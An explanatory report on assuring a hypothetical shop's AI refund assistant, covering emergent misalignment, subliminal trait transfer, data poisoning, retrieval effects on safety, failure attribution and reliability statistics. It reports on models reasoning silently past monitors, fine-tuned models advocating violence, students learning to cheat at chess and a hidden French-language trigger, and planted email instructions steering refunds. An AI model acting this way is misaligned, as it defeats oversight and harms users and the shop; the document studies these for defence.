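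One cause is that models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the institute's tests had managed at most about 6 minutes. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete this way has doubled roughly every year. This ability may come from improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. If so, it will probably keep growing as developers build better models.

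A refund decision takes far less than 40 minutes of thought, so the assistant's model may not need to write down any of the steps that matter. The shop should still save the reasoning with each refund. If the reasoning refers to an old email with instructions to approve the payment, an investigator has a good lead. If it doesn't, the investigator still has to check which documents the model read.

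### A coverage figure in the inventory

The shop cannot measure coverage for the hosted language model because it has no access to the model's activations. The vendor could supply a figure, but a figure for the original model might not apply to the shop's fine-tuned version. Barez and colleagues advise checking how faithful a replacement is on the specific model and task.

The shop could hire a researcher to train an autoencoder for its own filter. A useful entry would record both the result and how the researcher measured coverage. The details below are invented.

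| Field | Entry for the filter |
|---|---|
| What the features replace | Activations at layer 6 of 12 |
| Messages used | 50,000 from last quarter |
| Variance explained | 92% |
| Same decision from the features alone | 98% of messages |
| Features that recurred in a second training run | 45% |
| Intended use | Investigating wrong scores |
| Not tested | Messages unlike last quarter's |

The row on decisions is the easiest to use. If the shop receives 1,000 messages a day, the features alone would lead to a different decision on about 20 of them. The engineers could look at those messages first, and should not trust any explanation of the filter's scores for them.

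The figures would also help the shop notice changes. If variance explained fell from 92 to 80 percent after a new product launch, customers would probably be writing about things that the features do not cover, and the engineers would need to check the labels again. The shop could send messages with unusually large errors to a human, although it would have to test whether the filter makes more mistakes on them.

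But the shop could not use the 92 percent to compare the filter with a different model, since the result depends on the layer, the messages and the number of active features. It also could not treat the other 8 percent as a limit on how much harm the filter can do. In the two-card example, 1 percent of the variance decided every refund. The security lead would learn even less about a new kind of attack from the figure, because the researcher calculated it from messages customers had already sent.

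## Experiments that change one part and observe the whole

Researchers can also study how a part affects a system without looking inside it, by changing that part, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the results. They have done this with fine-tunes, training data and retrieved documents, and the effects often went well beyond what an accurate description of the part would suggest.

### A narrow fine-tune with broad effects

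In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. An inventory could accurately list the model as "fine-tuned on insecure code" and still omit this behavior.

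Most later studies reused the original test, in which a language model grades answers to a few open questions, often eight. Domingues and colleagues built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data, so a model trained on insecure code could not score badly just by writing more insecure code.

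They measured each change as a share of the room a model had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of bad answers rises from 10 to 55 percent, the shift is the actual rise of 0.45 divided by the largest possible rise of 0.90, or 0.5. Averaged over the 13 datasets, the shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Shifts in the controls stayed near zero. The same training data can therefore have a large effect on one model and almost none on another, and model size did not predict which.

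These figures come from one training run per combination. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, which may explain part of its score. Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may have kept the fine-tune from reaching much of the model.

Two other studies challenge the idea that the effect is robust or mysterious. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. Just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to repair the model, and further training on risky advice did not undo the repair. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky training made the repaired model misaligned again. A standard test made up of harmful requests gave no strong sign of the problem, because the model had mainly changed how it answered innocent questions.

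Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, could partly predict which prompts would get harmful answers before any fine-tuning. They averaged the original model's activations on the training examples and measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the closest prompts tended to get the most harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Predictions for single prompts are probably less accurate, because Li and colleagues averaged results over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could help predict behavior afterward.

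The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues reduced the misalignment by 52.5 percent on average by rewriting advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. A description of only the data's subject matter would leave out this difference.

The shop fine-tuned its model on ordinary customer chats, so these experiments give no particular reason to think its model is misaligned. But they show that testing only refund decisions would be too narrow. The vendor, which has access to the model's activations, could use the distance method to choose which other topics to test first.

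### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the insecure-code experiment, a reader could at least see that something was wrong with the training data. Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls.
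2. They asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything else.
3. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
4. They asked the student to name its favorite animal, and it often chose owls.

The preference passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Later studies disagreed about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of storing a fine-tune as a small add-on. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

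W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the rank r sets how many independent directions it can have. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 add-on needs 8,192 numbers instead of almost 17 million. Nief and colleagues found that the trait transferred best at middle ranks and not at all when training changed all the weights.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison but used, for each rank, the learning rate (the size of each training step) that transferred the trait best. The effect was no longer weak at low ranks. After training on about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. Because the learning rates were chosen to maximize transfer, these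 figures show how strong the effect can get. Full fine-tuning needed far more data to pass on the trait. Small fine-tunes, such as the shop's add-on, are therefore not protected by their size.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether the two models need a shared base. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differed in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

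| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. A shared base is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the signal depends partly on internal features specific to one model, so it has less effect on a different model.

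Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that traits more worrying than a taste for owls can pass in the same way. They made a teacher cheat at computer chess and trained students on its number lists, using the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating tendency. In another test, a student partly learned a hidden rule to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. It answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names.

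This makes lineage relevant to safety. Someone could read every line of a training file, find nothing wrong, and still not know whether a model trained on it will pick up a bad trait. They would also need to know which model wrote the data and whether that model shares a base model with the one being trained.

The shop's record lists its fine-tune as release 4.1 plus 12,000 past chats. Suppose an earlier chatbot, built on the same base, wrote some of the shop's replies in those chats. If somebody later discovers that the chatbot tended to invent refund rules, the shop should retest its assistant even if every chat looks correct. It can do this only if the record names the chatbot. If the chatbot had a different base, the retest would be less urgent but still worth doing.

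Attackers can also plant behavior in a model through its training data, which is called data poisoning. In a 2025 study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic found that a small, nearly constant number of malicious documents was enough to plant a simple hidden behavior in models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on much more clean text. The researchers do not know whether the pattern holds for still larger models or more harmful behavior. Until they do, a supplier's assurance that it has checked 99.9 percent of its training data is little help in judging how much influence the rest could have.

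### Retrieved documents and safety

Retrieval leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can make a safe model less safe even when the retrieved documents are safe. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five related paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave notably more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

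Harmful paragraphs explained only a small part of this. Only 5.3 percent of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and Llama-3-8B still answered unsafely 7.9 percent of the time when given safe sets. Sometimes a model put harmless information to bad use, such as using a text about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge of its own, which it had withheld when it had no documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed, answering unsafely 0.3 percent of the time without documents and 0.7 percent with safe ones.

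However, An and colleagues also changed the instructions between the two conditions, telling models that had documents to answer from them. That instruction may have caused some of the increase.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found a similar decline when they gave five models access to Wikipedia or web search. They conclude that safety instructions in the prompt do not solve the problem, although the instructions often helped in their tests. Gemma refused 88 percent of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 61 percent with web search, and 79 percent with web search and safety instructions.

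*RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) ran a more controlled test, asking five small open models harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. All five models were least safe when a document contained the answer. They were safest with unrelated documents, so extra text alone does not seem to make them less safe.

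With documents on the same topic, three models were about as safe as without documents, or safer, while Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe, falling from third safest of the five models to least safe. A buyer who chose a model by its safety score without retrieval could therefore choose one that is less safe than the alternatives when retrieval is used.

Agents that retrieve records of their own past actions may have a related problem. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes records that were harmless in themselves but led an agent to act unsafely in a new situation, because they emphasized completing the task. The refund assistant's archive may contain many emails about approved refunds, which might make the assistant too willing to approve the next one.

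None of these studies tested refund decisions, but the shop could borrow the four-condition design. It could run the same 200 test messages with no documents, with policies only, with policies and unrelated emails, and with policies and the customer's own emails. If approvals rose only in the last condition, the shop would know that the archive was affecting decisions. It would then need to check whether the emails contained good reasons for the extra approvals.

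### Tracing a failure to one agent and one step

Researchers in these experiments know which part they changed, but someone investigating a failure in everyday use has to work backward from the result. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied how well language models can do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. For each failure, human experts identified the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, meaning the earliest step where correcting the agent's action, and continuing correctly from there, would have turned the failure into a success.

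The work was hard even for people. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on it and were at first unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Language models did much worse. Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 21 percent for random guessing. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but accuracy was only 14.2 percent, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell to almost zero.

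These results are from 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, so current models would probably do better. The methods were more useful for finding patterns than for diagnosing single cases. In one system with many recorded failures, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most. The shop could use such a tool to decide which part to improve first, but not to determine who or what was responsible for last Tuesday's wrong refund.

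Choosing the earliest decisive step can also draw attention away from another fault. Suppose the search retrieves an old email with planted instructions, and the language model then follows them. Correcting either step would have prevented the wrong refund, but the rule selects the search because it came first. If the shop fixes only the search, the model will still follow planted instructions that arrive some other way.

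### When removing a part changes nothing

A removal test measures a part's influence by switching it off and running the system again. Nief and colleagues ran one on a model that had acquired a preference for certain animals. When they switched off the model's add-on only while it processed the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the preference disappeared. But they warn that the remaining parts may interfere with one another, so a smaller group of them might still produce a strong effect even if all of them together produce a weak one.

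Removal tests can also fail when two parts do the same job. Suppose the shop adds a rule to its code that rejects any refund above the order's price. It then sends 100 test messages with planted instructions to pay too much. The filter and the price rule can each block all 100 attempts alone, so when an engineer switches off only one of them, the other still blocks every attempt. The measured influence of each part is therefore zero. One manager might drop the filter because of its result and another might drop the rule for the same reason, after which all 100 attempts would succeed.

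Shapley values avoid this mistake by also testing smaller combinations. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's joint gains among its members. To calculate a part's value, start with none of the parts and add them one at a time, recording how much the result improves when that part joins. Then average the improvement over every possible order. For part i in a system of n parts:

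φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the result with only those parts switched on. In the example, the filter adds 100 blocked attempts if it is switched on first and none if it is switched on second, so its Shapley value is the average, 50, and the price rule's is also 50.

The same values can fit a very different arrangement. Suppose instead that the filter only marks suspicious messages and a review queue holds the marked ones for a human, so that neither is useful without the other.

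| Switched on | Filter and price rule: attempts blocked | Filter and review queue: attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Filter only | 100 | 0 |
| Other part only | 100 | 0 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| **Influence of each part, by removal** | 0 | 100 |
| **Shapley value of each part** | 50 | 50 |

The shop could lose either part of the first pair without immediate harm, but losing either part of the second pair would let every attempt through. Both pairs have the same Shapley values, so the shop should also keep the results for each combination of parts.

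Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. The refund assistant's nine parts have 512 combinations, and 20 parts would have more than a million. Researchers can reduce the work by testing a random sample of orderings of the parts. For some parts, "switched off" has no clear meaning. Without its language model the assistant does nothing, so an engineer has to substitute an older model, a human or a fixed reply, and the result depends on the choice. Both measures also describe a part's effect only in the tests researchers ran. That effect may be much smaller than the harm from the worst possible replacement for the part.

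### Which changes should cancel earlier test results

After a change, the shop should stop relying on any test result that the change could have altered until it runs the test again.

| Change to the refund assistant | Results to cancel | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New base model from the vendor | All tests involving the language model or its fine-tune | The same fine-tuning data can affect two base models very differently |
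| New fine-tune | All tests of the model's behavior, including on unrelated topics | Narrow training can have broad effects |
| Edited prompt | All tests of the model's behavior | A trait can be strong under one prompt and weak under another |
| New kind of document in the search | Tests of refund decisions and refusals | Even safe documents can change a model's answers |
| Filter retrained or removed | Tests of every protection against the same attacks | Another part may have depended on the filter, or covered for it |
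| Lower refund limit in the code | Tests of the limit | The code enforces the limit whatever the model requests |

One of Nief and colleagues' experiments supports applying the row on prompts strictly, even to small edits. A fine-tuned model mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with its usual system prompt and in 12.9 percent with an empty one. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent, so a tester who used the empty prompt would have missed most of the effect of fine-tuning.

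Each customer email adds to the archive, but the shop can't rerun every test whenever one arrives. It could repeat the retrieval tests every month with a fresh sample of emails, and treat earlier results as invalid as soon as it adds a different kind of document, such as phone call transcripts.

A short daily test could also help the shop notice changes that the vendor does not announce. Across the 104 fine-tunes that Domingues and colleagues tested, scores on the original eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the overall shift on the full test. But two fine-tunes with identical scores on the short test typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they differed most. The shop can therefore use a short test as a warning that the model has changed, but it should not use a good score to reinstate results that a known change has canceled.

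## What testing can guarantee about a part nobody understands

When the shop repeats a canceled test, it needs to know how many passes are enough. It can work this out statistically without knowing how the part works, because the calculation uses only the number of tests and failures.

### When every test passes

Suppose that each refund the assistant pays has a probability p of being wrong. The probability that n independent refunds are all correct is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop chooses a small number α, such as 5 percent, and runs enough tests that

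(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, or equivalently n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

If all n test refunds are correct, the shop can state with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is below p. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the shop needs 2,995 tests. At that confidence level, dividing 3 by p gives nearly the same number, 3,000.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the testing method is, not the probability that this particular assistant fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. If the true failure rate were 0.1 percent or higher, at most 5 percent of such trials would end with no failures.

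The tests must be a random sample of real use. The shop could run the assistant for six days and have a person check every refund before the money leaves. At 500 refunds a day, that makes 3,000 checks. If the checker finds no mistakes, the expected loss from wrong refunds is at most

0.001 × 500 refunds × $200 = $100 a day

with 95 percent confidence, provided that later requests resemble those in the trial. This is an average, equal to one wrong $200 refund every two days. It leaves out refunds that the assistant wrongly refuses, which need a sample of their own.

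| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passing | Time at 500 refunds a day | Highest expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | Less than a day | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 days | $100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 60 days | $10 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 20 months | $1 |

A shop that decides in advance to allow one wrong refund in its sample needs about 4,740 tests for the 0.1 percent limit. If the engineers change the prompt after a mistake, they have a different system and must start counting again.

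A system with a low failure rate can still fail often if it is used heavily. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier statistical work on language models for estimating only the probability of failure, and not the chance of getting through a future period without one. If the assistant gets 0.1 percent of refunds wrong, it has a 61 percent chance of getting through a day of 500 refunds without a mistake, but only a 3 percent chance of getting through seven such days.

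### Failures too rare to test for

Demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Critical aircraft equipment often has a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or 342,000 years. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 34 years.

Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They found one theoretical exception. The amount of testing depends on the number of decisions, so testers can cover years of use quickly if a system acts rarely and each test is fast. In their example, a system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need only 16 days of testing. But somebody also has to judge whether each result is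 correct. If checking a refund takes two minutes, checking 2,995 takes 100 hours and checking 299,572 takes almost 10,000.

The refund assistant doesn't need to meet aircraft standards for $200 mistakes, but it could make more expensive ones. Suppose that emailing the customer archive to a stranger would cost the shop $1 million. The expected loss would stay below $100 a day only if this happened in fewer than one in 5 million cases. Showing that would take about 15 million tests without a failure, which is as many refunds as the shop handles in 82 years.

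Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They considered an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this observer, the probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure would first require a billion hours of testing without one.

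Finding and fixing faults does not overcome the limits of testing. Faults that cause frequent errors show up early, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a worse fault, so the program's earlier record does not fully count as evidence of its reliability until the repaired version has run for a long time.

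Faster computers have since made it practical to run very large numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging the answers then matter more. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

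### Combining tests with earlier evidence

One reply to these arguments is that assessors usually know something before testing, such as how similar products have performed or how carefully the developers worked. In Bayesian inference, an assessor expresses this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But the result can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify.

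In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, then uses whichever prior fits them and gives the lowest confidence after testing (*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, 2022).

For example, suppose the shop has good reason to be 90 percent sure that its assistant's failure rate is at most 0.01 percent, and wants to show that the rate is at most 0.1 percent. The worst prior puts the 90 percent at exactly 0.01 percent and the other 10 percent just above 0.1 percent, where a bad assistant has the best chance of passing. After n passes, the confidence is

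0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 percent after 830 tests. If the shop starts out 80 percent sure, it needs 1,731 tests, and if it starts out 50 percent sure, it needs 3,270, which is more than the simple method takes. (The two methods define confidence differently. Here it is a probability that the rate is below the limit.)

In the same example, the method cannot show that the rate is below 0.001 percent, because the shop's prior belief allows the true rate to be anywhere up to 0.01 percent. The worst prior puts all the probability just above 0.001 percent, so the confidence stays at zero however many tests the assistant passes.

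The shop also needs evidence for the 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine good releases from the vendor would give 10/11, or 91 percent. But the shop would need about 30,000 tests of each release to know that its failure rate was below 0.01 percent. The releases would also have to be similar, which is doubtful when the same fine-tuning data can affect two base models so differently.

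Tests can also provide less evidence when their results are correlated. If 3,000 test messages are slight rewordings of 30 originals, they may provide little more evidence than the 30. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when an assessor allows for such dependence and has only weak prior evidence, further passes can eventually lower confidence that the system is reliable enough. This happens because a long run of successes also fits a system that is slightly worse than required and whose successes come in streaks, a possibility that a conservative assessor has to take seriously.

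*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) gives worst-case probabilities that software will run without failure. The shop could use these to answer the question about getting through a week, but it would still need prior beliefs that somebody can defend.

### Estimating failures from near misses

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to measure how close a model comes to failing. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a safety certificate based on such measurements. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. Then a developer or independent assessor uses two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to check whether the system meets that limit. Neither tool needs access to the model's weights.

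Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the basic method for classifiers, models that choose among fixed labels. For an image, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image, each with small random changes.
2. Run each copy through the model and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and check again. If they still don't, stop and report "Fail".
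4. Use the curve's average and spread to calculate how often a wrong label's confidence would exceed a threshold, such as 60 percent.

In one example with 10,000 copies, the wrong-label scores averaged 49.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 60 percent threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal curve, about 95.9 percent of them fall below the threshold, so the model would make a confident mistake on about 4.1 percent of such copies.

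RoMA uses the curve, so it can estimate the rate of a failure that never occurred in the sample. In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared its estimates with those of an exact method that divides up the whole range of inputs and measures the unsafe part. On six small artificial networks, the two agreed to within about one percentage point. On all five networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the exact method ran out of time after 24 hours, so nobody knows how accurate RoMA's figures for them were. Levy and Perl's account could lead readers to think that the comparison included these five.

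The six networks also failed often, on between 10.6 and 95 percent of inputs. An error of one percentage point matters little at those rates, but it is ten times the refund assistant's limit of 0.1 percent. Levy and Perl call the result of their procedure a "definitive" upper bound, which should not be below the true value, but RoMA's estimate of the failure rate was too low for four of the six networks.

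The weakest assumption is that the scores follow a normal curve. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13 percent of images produced normally distributed scores before the transformation. Even after it, RoMA reported "Fail" for about 10 percent of images in one experiment and 18 percent in another. Passing the check for normality also provides almost no evidence about the part of the curve used to estimate rare failures. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores is usually little more than three.

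Text causes further problems. Levy and colleagues tested two small language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 82 percent of sentences with one model and 75 percent with the other. When they added typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. The estimates were still close (94.44 percent against an exact 94.61 for the better model), but they lacked the formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the range of inputs until the scores become normally distributed. That may restore the certificate, but the new range may exclude typing errors that the shop's customers will still make.

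RoMA also measures something narrower than failure in everyday use. It tests whether small random changes to a single input alter the model's answer. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages the results over many inputs but skips those the model already gets wrong. The image classifier in the study was wrong on 6.3 percent of ordinary test images, yet its robustness scores for the ten image categories were all above 99.5 percent. The study used 100 images per category and allowed a statistical error of five percentage points, so the guarantee is much weaker than even those scores suggest.

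Levy and Perl illustrate the certificate with an emergency braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they report no measurements. They calculate the error margin with Hoeffding's inequality. If each image's score can be anywhere between 0 and 1, this formula requires about 2.3 billion billion images to reduce the margin to one in a billion with 99 percent confidence. They also compare a failure rate per image with a limit per hour, although a camera processes many images in an hour.

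Levy and Perl acknowledge several of these limits, including that random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. RoMA is therefore better suited to comparing models than to certifying one. The shop could use it to check how sensitive its filter is to changes in wording. Levy and Perl's idea of setting the acceptable failure rate in advance is useful with any testing method. If the finance manager writes down "$100 a day" before the trial, nobody can adjust the limit afterward to fit the result.

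### Unfamiliar cases and wrong answer keys

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) addresses two weaknesses of any test result. People may use a system in situations that the tests did not cover, and some of the answers marked correct in the test data may be wrong.

Their example is a car's camera system that recognizes stop signs in Germany. They require 99.99 percent confidence that it misses a sign without warning at most 0.2 percent of the time. They assume that 0.05 percent of its use will be outside the tested conditions, for example after the car crosses into France. Since nobody can test everything outside those conditions, they assume the system always fails there. The table shows how each added consideration changes the failure rate that testing has to rule out.

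| Added to the argument | Highest failure rate allowed in testing |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| Use outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of the failures | 0.21% |
| A GPS check that detects most use outside Germany | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of test images | 0.15% |

Wrong labels have a large effect because a missed sign might match a wrong label and count as a success. With 100,000 test images and no other adjustments, accounting for wrong labels reduces the number of misses allowed from 149 to 64.

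The shop can do a similar calculation. Let t be the failure rate that testing has ruled out, c the share of refunds that are wrong but that the human checker approves, and s the share of refunds unlike any in the trial. Then

wrong refunds ≤ (1 − s)(t + c) + s

With t = 0.1 percent, c = 0.1 percent and s = 0.2 percent, the total is about 0.4 percent, and the highest expected loss rises from $100 to about $400 a day. More testing could remove only $100 of this. The shop can reduce the rest only by checking refunds more carefully or recognizing unfamiliar requests.

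The estimate of s is partly guesswork. Kläs and colleagues advise basing it on records of past use and deliberately pessimistic expert judgment. They also recommend monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, but doubt that anyone can reliably measure how well the more advanced ones work, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

### Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

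Kläs and colleagues multiply the model's failure rate by the share of failures the monitor misses. This is valid because they measure the monitor on cases where the model has failed. Multiplying two separately measured failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent.

Suppose the shop's filter misses 10 percent of messages with planted instructions, and the language model follows 5 percent of them. If the failures are independent, 0.5 percent of such messages get past both. If the filter misses every message that fools the model, the figure is 5 percent, ten times as high. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

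both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two sets of failures. If ρ is 0.3, about 2.5 percent of the messages get past both safeguards, five times the share you get by multiplying the two failure rates.

Programs developed separately may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of the inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Other experiments confirmed the result.

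Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 10 percent of attacks are hard, and each of two safeguards misses 10 percent of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each safeguard then misses 1 percent of all attacks, and multiplying those rates gives 0.01 percent as the share that gets past both. The true share is 10 percent of 10 percent of 10 percent, or 0.1 percent, even though neither safeguard influences the other.

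Language models have this problem too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A buyer who used them as independent checks on each other would have caught almost none of those errors.

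Taking a vote among many models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

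Gorbett and colleagues tested the common advice to pair models from different families. They used probes on the models' activations to measure how often two models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, mixing families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared mistakes rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. Each model's accuracy also matters, so a different but weaker checker may be no improvement.

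They also propose a check that needs no answer key. The shop could ask two models separately whether a customer is owed a refund, and then whether the same customer is *not* owed one. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share a mistake. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared mistakes, but it misses every case where both models consistently give the same wrong answer.

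Without assuming independence, the shop can say that two safeguards together let through no more attacks than the better one alone. To claim more, it should test them as a pair. If the pair stops all of 2,995 randomly chosen attacks, the 0.1 percent limit applies to similar attacks. Butler and Finelli warn against inferring independence from the absence of joint failures in a shorter test. If two programs fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably show no joint failure.

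### Silent updates and hostile users

All these calculations assume that the system and its inputs stay the same after the tests. If the vendor replaces the language model without notice, the 2,995 passes came from a model the shop no longer uses. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, but the shop can't follow that rule if it doesn't know about the update.

Continued sampling helps detect later changes in the model. Suppose a person checks 20 randomly chosen refunds each day, and an unannounced update raises the failure rate to 2 percent. By the formula for zero failures, the shop has a 95 percent chance of finding a wrong refund within 149 checks, or about eight days. By then the expected loss could be as much as $16,000. Checking 100 refunds a day would cut the delay to about a day and a half. But to show again that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the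 shop would need to check another 2,995 refunds from the new model and find no failures.

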